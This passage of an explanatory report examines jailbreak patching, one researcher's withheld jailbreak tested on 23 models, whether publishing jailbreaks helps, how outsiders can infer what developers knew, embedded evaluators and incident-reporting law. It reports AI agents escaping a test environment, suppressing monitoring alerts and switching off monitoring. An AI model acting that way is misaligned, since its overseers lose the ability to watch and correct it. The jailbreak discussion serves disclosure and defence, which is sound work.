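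Jailbreaks that extract information rarely allow a fix of the second sort. The answer itself is the harm, so there is no later step at which to ask for confirmation, and the developer has to recognise either the request or the answer. A classifier learns to do this from examples. Training it on a reported jailbreak teaches it to block prompts like it, but a prompt with the same purpose in an unfamiliar form may still get through. Training the model itself to refuse has a similar weakness, because the model usually keeps the dangerous knowledge and learns only when to withhold it.

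Developers can broaden a fix by training on many variations of the reported jailbreak. They can also check the model's answers, which tend to look alike however the user phrased the request, unless the jailbreak disguises the answer too. But broader fixes also block more harmless requests. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier launch before it added the new classifier. Anthropic could stop nearly all cyber jailbreaks by having the model refuse every question about security, but then the people who defend software couldn't use it either.

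Even a fix for one instance may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic relies on other defences against repeated attempts. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly so that staff can investigate jailbreaks, and a hundred near-identical attempts from one account should attract attention.

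A developer could test whether a patch fixes a whole type of failure or only the reported example by giving the patched model to people who haven't seen the patch and asking them to cause the same failure in a different way. Rerunning the original prompt only tests the reported example.

### One jailbreak on 23 models

Barton-Cooper later did something similar with 23 models from seven companies, not including OpenAI. He tried a jailbreak that he had begun reporting to developers in September 2025 and has never published in full.

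He had found the jailbreak by accident. As part of a research programme, he had built a tool that generated realistic examples of AI agents misbehaving, so that others could train monitors to detect such behaviour. He then wondered whether a criminal could reuse the tool's prompt. It took him two or three hours to turn the prompt into a reliable jailbreak of one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried. He later searched the literature and found that other people had already documented every technique in it. Only the combination was new, and it may not have stayed new for long, because a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny independently developed a prompt using similar techniques, which worked on GPT-5.2.

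For the larger test, Barton-Cooper used 179 forbidden requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. He sent each request to each model twice, once directly and once inside the jailbreak. Where a model allowed it, he ran the test with and without step-by-step reasoning. Another model graded the answers for how specific and convincing they were, and he counted only perfect scores as successes. The table gives the jailbreak's success rates for three companies whose models changed a lot.

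| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100% | Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5: 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: about 100% | Muse Spark 1.1: 0% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 99.4% without reasoning, 23.5% with | Kimi K3: about 20% without reasoning, 0% with |

Newer models from other companies resisted the jailbreak less well. It worked nearly every time on all the DeepSeek models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests without reasoning and 19 with it. Its successor in the test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did better but still gave several complete answers.

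The jailbreak backfired on some models. Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the requests when Barton-Cooper asked directly, but none when he used the jailbreak. It answered mostly on the grounds that the information was already public. Kimi K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86 per cent of its reasoning records. A jailbreak built from familiar parts can evidently make a well-trained model more likely to refuse than a plain request would.

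Barton-Cooper also removed parts of the prompt one at a time, though only on some of the older models and without reasoning. Removing one part cut the jailbreak's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, but without the same part it still worked 47 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If both developers had built a filter that recognised only that part, an attacker could have dropped it and still succeeded about half as often against Gemini, while the attack on Claude would almost never have worked. The same patch may therefore protect one company's models much better than another's.

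The evidence doesn't show that Pliny's reports caused any of the improvement. The companies released new models with better safety training and more classifiers, and many of these changes would have come anyway. The companies may have learned of the combination from Pliny, or their own testers may have found it. Newer models from Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all improved sharply, as one would expect if the whole industry was getting better at this.

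Grok seems to offer the strongest evidence of Barton-Cooper's influence, but SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed that it fixed the jailbreak he tested. Grok 4 was among the easiest models to jailbreak when he first tried it, between September and November 2025. By the later test, Grok models resisted well, and Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer, a partly complete one about cyberattacks. SpaceXAI seems to have added safeguards to models that it had already released, and Barton-Cooper thinks it may have fixed this particular jailbreak.

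Some of his own results are evidence against this. SpaceXAI's outer filter blocked 30 to 41 per cent of the requests when he sent them directly, and none when he used the jailbreak. If the company had updated the filter in response to his email, it should have detected the jailbreak prompt. The refusals came from the model, whose reasoning often mentioned a biological risk flag just before it declined a biology question. That looks more like the result of general work on biological safety than a response to one report, though SpaceXAI could also have trained the model on his prompt.

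Whatever the cause, Grok's resistance was narrow. FAR.AI still broke Grok 4.5 easily in July 2026 by combining mostly public tricks. A company that tested only Barton-Cooper's prompt would have thought the model was nearly safe.

The best evidence that a report caused a fix would be the developer's own dated record of the change. Without that record, a researcher could test the same version of a model just before and just after reporting. If the model began to refuse the reported jailbreak while unreported ones of similar difficulty still worked, the report probably caused the change. Barton-Cooper compared different models over most of a year, which is useful for judging the industry's progress but can't separate the effect of his reports from everything else that changed.

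### What publication adds

A private report can help only the companies that receive it. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak worked on different models without adjustment, so a fix at Anthropic didn't protect people using DeepSeek. Several of the weakest models have open weights, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't update the copies people already have, and publication may be the only way to reach the people running them. Zico Kolter, chief scientist of Gray Swan, says that anyone hosting such a model needs to know whether it has "reasonable alignment built in", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

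These benefits don't depend on whether the first developer already knew. If Google has recorded a jailbreak of Gemini and decided not to fix it, Google learns nothing from a published result, but the result is still new information for a hospital choosing between Gemini and Claude and for a ministry deciding whether to regulate either. Competitors can run the same test on their own models.

Publication also lets other people check a claim. Much of the argument over Fable 5 depended on Anthropic's statement that weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic's account names those models but omits the prompts and answers, so outside readers can't repeat the comparison. They have to rely on Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the result, and on its report of CAISI's view. A detailed public record might have settled the question in days, but it would also have given everyone the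 technique while Fable 5 was still unpatched.

A company may find a public ranking harder to ignore than a private email. FAR.AI published its audit as a leaderboard, with a proposed minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already run in their products. A developer near the bottom therefore can't easily say that the defences are impractical. Gray Swan launched a similar project in late 2026, and Kolter hopes it will start a "race to the top".

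There isn't yet good evidence that such rankings lead developers to fix failures. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's audit. Four months later, on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to jailbreak Gemini 4 Neon for help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time. But the two organisations used different tests, and Google may have planned the improvement long before anyone ranked its models.

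The main drawback of publication is that attackers read it too. They can use a working prompt the same day, while a developer may need weeks to train and check a new classifier. Vague descriptions also carry some risk. Barton-Cooper worried that a general account of his techniques might help someone rebuild the jailbreak, and that naming the weakest models would show attackers where to go. He published the success rates and a general description but withheld the prompt, and he offered a private report to developers and government institutes.

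Describing the jailbreak but withholding the exact combination of parts seems about right when it still works on several public models. The parts were already in the literature, so the description gave attackers little, while finding the exact combination had taken days of testing. Pliny independently wrote a similar prompt, which suggests that secrecy gave less protection than one might hope. It still provided some time, which a developer could have used if it had read its email.

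Research tools can help attackers, as jailbreaks can. Barton-Cooper's tool had a good purpose and would have looked harmless in a list of released software, but a few hours' work could have turned it into a universal jailbreak. He now advises other researchers to ask, before they release a tool, how many changes would turn it into an attack.

Gray Swan publishes results for 78 models on 17 tests and explains its methods, but it keeps the test questions private so that they stay out of training data. This also keeps them from attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check individual questions and have to trust Gray Swan's judgement and independence. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has developed 12 tests with the chip company Nvidia, which might raise doubts about its independence, but iAfrica reports that an Nvidia model came last for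 prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 94.3 per cent of the time.

### Are new jailbreak papers worth writing?

Even a jailbreak that is safe to publish may not be worth a research paper. The AI security researcher Javier Rando argues that most new jailbreak papers add little. He compares the field to the ImageNet competition, in which research groups competed for slightly better scores at recognising images. He says a typical paper alters a method known to work on certain models and reports that it now works 5 per cent more often, without teaching readers anything new about why the safeguards fail.

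His best evidence is that many researchers still test defences with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than the slightly better versions published later. If the improvements mattered much, researchers would presumably have switched.

Rando would discourage papers that offer another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request, since everyone knows that both can jailbreak models. He sees almost as little value in showing that a small change gets a jailbreak past a recent patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

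He does want people to publish attacks that defeat a defence its makers claimed was robust, because these can overturn what others believed. He also values new types of vulnerability, such as attacks that directly alter a model's internal activity, and work on new products and settings, including agents and models that handle images and sound. Powerful agents did not yet exist when he wrote this. The later break-ins by agents and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent suggest that he was right to encourage work on them.

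Rando records three replies from colleagues. One is that researchers judge the importance of their own work poorly and will nearly always think it is the exception, so reviewers should help decide. He accepts this, but thinks that asking the question early still does some good. Another is that modest papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would still prefer those people to start on more promising problems.

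The first of these replies may be stronger than he allows. A researcher outside the companies often can't tell whether she has found a variation or something new until a developer or another expert has looked at it. Barton-Cooper's case gives the second reply some support, because each technique was old but the combination still broke models from several companies. By Rando's standard, the jailbreak itself would hardly deserve a paper, but the comparison of 23 models might, because it uses one fixed attack to measure defences, a use of jailbreaks he supports.

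His standard also concerns what other researchers learn, which is different from what a developer needs to know. If someone finds a new fictional scenario that gets weapons advice out of Gemini, Google should hear about it that day, even if it would be worthless as a paper.

The third reply is that the field might be making real progress. Rando agrees that AI products have become harder to break, but he attributes most of this to the many hidden components that companies add around their models. He thinks that protection against the most determined attackers remains unsolved, and that the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to understand what works. Barton-Cooper's results partly support this, because most of the models that the jailbreak beat almost every time lacked outside safeguards. But Kimi K3, an open-weights model, refused all 179 requests with reasoning switched on, usually after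 it had itself identified the prompt as a jailbreak, so at least some of the improvement seems to be in the models.

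## How much can the public record show about what a developer knew?

Outsiders who can't see a developer's internal records have to use its publications and tests of its products to infer what its staff knew. Both kinds of evidence can be misleading.

### What an outside test can show

An outside test shows how one version of a model behaved through one interface on one date. Suppose a researcher sends the malicious meeting invitation to the invented email assistant 200 times in January, gets 30 leaks, and submits a paper to a conference that month. In March the company adds a confirmation step before attachments go to new addresses, and in July the paper appears. Its figures are correct, but a reader who tries the attack in July gets no leaks. He may think she made a mistake, or that the company added the step because of her, though it may have planned it before she began.

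A product often keeps the same name after such a change. Barton-Cooper's first results for Grok probably went out of date this way, while the models were still available under the same names. Researchers can limit the problem by stating the model version, interface, settings and dates, and by repeating a few of the attacks just before publication.

Testing a model through only one interface can hide where a weakness lies. Suppose two companies' chat apps each answer 4 of 100 forbidden requests. The first company's model refuses the other 96 by itself. The second company's model would answer 40, but a safeguard classifier blocks 36 of those answers. The two apps look equally safe from outside, but a business that used the second model without the classifier would get all 40 harmful answers. A researcher who tests only that unfiltered version sees the 40 answers but can't tell whether the weakness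 reaches users of the app. The company may have measured the same 40 and accepted them because of the classifier.

Testing the whole product, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend, gives more relevant but usually noisier results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds sources of variation. In the same article, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to make sure that results apply outside the settings tested.

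Some failures never reach a version that outsiders can test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release, while the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on facts about a company's procedures that nobody can test by sending prompts, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, working inside a developer. But it is right about the Hugging Face attack, which involved an unreleased model.

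### What silence and claims of prior knowledge can show

Developers choose what goes into a system card, and Astra's doesn't describe the new jailbreaks that OpenAI found. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are understandable, but a reader can't tell which of them explains a particular omission, or whether the developer's staff never saw the failure.

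The more of its recorded failures a developer publishes, the more strongly a failure's absence from the public record suggests that the developer didn't know about it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that staff had recorded a failure, and then finds no mention of it in the system card. If the developer publishes one in five of the failures it records, the chance falls only to about 55 per cent. If it publishes nine in ten, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. No developer appears to have disclosed what fraction of its recorded failures it publishes.

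Sometimes a developer is silent about a failure because it doesn't know about it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, and that it revised a past rating of chemical and biological risk as a result. An outsider who found the gap early might have assumed that Anthropic knew about it and kept quiet.

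A developer's published conclusions may also be more confident than its evidence. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and found that the report didn't adequately support this. METR had much more internal data when it reviewed the August version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So even people who can read a company's internal records may disagree about whether it has, in effect, already seen a warning sign.

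Companies also control which research papers their staff publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review. Current and former researchers described a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and said the company had stopped a paper about vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind replied that it doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. DeepMind said that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Outsiders can't tell which account of the ChatGPT paper is right. Even if DeepMind didn't block it, the six-month delay means that a failure staff wrote up in January might not appear in a paper until July or later.

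If a developer claims it already knew about a failure but gives no date, outsiders can't check whether its staff recorded the failure before or after the outside report. The claim is more credible when it hurts the company. In a bug bounty program, a developer may avoid a payment by saying it already knew. After an accident, the same claim is closer to an admission of fault, which is one reason to believe OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff had in May and June 2026.

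### Do lawsuits discourage written records?

In a negligence case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm and didn't take reasonable care. A dated tracker entry showing that a prompt produced weapons advice in 31 of 200 attempts would help establish that the harm was foreseeable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that a developer has a perverse incentive not to acknowledge a jailbreak report.

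Their evidence that liability gives developers a reason to leave failures out of the records is reasonable, but they have little evidence that developers do so. The legal scholars they cite were warning about what liability could do. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, and later walked back its support after a public backlash. That shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that anyone there, or at any other developer, left a failure out of the records because of it. A small or disorganised safety team would explain an unanswered email just as well as fear of liability would.

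A lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 provides better evidence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping their test environment. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also uses OpenAI's publications against it, including an October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

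A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from this that publishing less is safer. But publishing less also carries a legal risk, because Bonta also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. OpenAI's spokesman cited the same kind of publication in the company's defence, as proof of an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem.

The suit shows that a developer's disclosures can be used against it, but it shows little about what staff write down in private. OpenAI evidently kept enough records to reconstruct the incident in detail. Engineers also need records to fix problems. Ignorance is an unreliable defence, because a court can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about. Fear of lawsuits probably affects how staff write more than whether they write at all. They might discuss the worst findings by phone,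 or send them to the company's lawyers in the hope that legal privilege will keep the findings out of court.

### Ways to make prior knowledge checkable

An auditor could settle many cases by reading the developer's dated internal records. She could pick 100 outside reports at random and look for each failure in the developer's issue tracker. The tracker's log would show when staff created and edited each entry. If 60 of the reports matched an entry that predated them, the share for all reports would probably lie between 50 and 70 per cent. No developer has published this share. The auditor would need to decide beforehand what counts as a match, and she would still miss failures that staff saw but never recorded.

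A developer can also prove the date of a record without showing the record until it needs to. This uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint.

1. Staff describe the failure in a file and add a long random string, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing likely descriptions.
2. They calculate the file's fingerprint. In practice nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file, or make a different file with the same fingerprint.
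3. They publish the fingerprint somewhere that records the date and that the company can't alter later.
4. If an outsider reports the failure, they show her the file. She calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

A company with many records can publish a single fingerprint that covers them all. It makes a fingerprint of each record, combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. To reveal one record out of 1,000, it would show that record and about ten of the intermediate fingerprints, and the other 999 records would stay secret.

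A match proves only that the file existed by a certain date, not that it is accurate or that anyone with the power to delay a release had read it. A company could cheat by sealing thousands of vague guesses and opening only the one that came true, so it should publish how many records it seals and make each one specific enough to test. The method can't expose a company that denies having known, because the company can leave the file sealed. Outsiders could use the same method to prove when they found a jailbreak without revealing how the jailbreak works.

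It would be simpler for a developer to publish statistics on how many outside findings were duplicates, how many of those its own staff had found first, and how long fixes took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add the number of times a company overrode an independent expert's view of a jailbreak's severity. Fix times can mislead. If a company fixes six of ten failures within five days and leaves the other four open for a year, its average for completed fixes is still five days or less, so it should also report how many failures remain open and for how long. Someone outside the company would still have to check the figures.

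### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". These evaluators could, in principle, read internal records that other outsiders can only guess at.

They then had to negotiate over what they could publish. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI published its own principles a few days later, which included time to fix problems before publication. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October OpenAI and Anthropic were still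 seeking strict control over publication because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and broadly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. METR doesn't need approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. Other evaluators get less, such as SecureBio, which does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

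The METR arrangement still lets Anthropic remove customer data, some details of model architecture, and legally privileged information. If staff send their most worrying findings to lawyers, METR may be unable to publish the evidence of what Anthropic knew. METR can at least describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic didn't remove anything, but readers know this only because METR told them.

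OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day of the California lawsuit, names METR, Apollo Research, and the research laboratories Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes the announcements at length.

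| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers that run only, in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
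| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

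The most serious restriction on learning what staff knew may be that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, raised this with the broadcaster. A failure that one employee mentions to another is more likely to appear in a chat than in a formal record. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. If an employee tells Apollo that a team knew about a failure in May, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

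METR's work at OpenAI could come closest to measuring prior knowledge. METR will look for failures in the training run that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it can see that run's monitoring records, so it could count how many of its findings OpenAI had already flagged. The announcement doesn't promise such a count, and METR will need enough time to read the material it can access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack got six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results were often wrong or missing key details.

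### What the law requires developers to report

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, and so is the accord that six companies signed at the White House in late September, which promises that they will work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require reporting, but only of serious incidents.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
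|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Four types of "critical safety incident" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred |
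| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

California's first two types require a death or bodily injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights or by a loss of control over the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during tests designed to provoke that behaviour.

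The EU counts an incident as serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have more exact deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

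An ordinary jailbreak doesn't meet any of these definitions. Even a universal jailbreak that gets instructions for a chemical weapon isn't reportable merely because it works. GPT-4o's flattery wouldn't have qualified by itself, although a death or serious illness that resulted from it might have counted under the EU's rules. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. Nobody died, so in California its status would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth type describes. It looks more like the serious cybersecurity breach in the EU's code.

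The deadlines in California, New York and the EU's code depend on when the developer finds out. If evidence of a break-in is unread among billions of runs, as it was in the Medicare case, the developer may not have a deadline yet. These rules should still create more dated records of what companies knew, but the public won't see most of them. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. It also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a false claim about a very dangerous failure but not one about a routine jailbreak. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the California office, but a researcher's working jailbreak wouldn't meet the definition if it had harmed no one.
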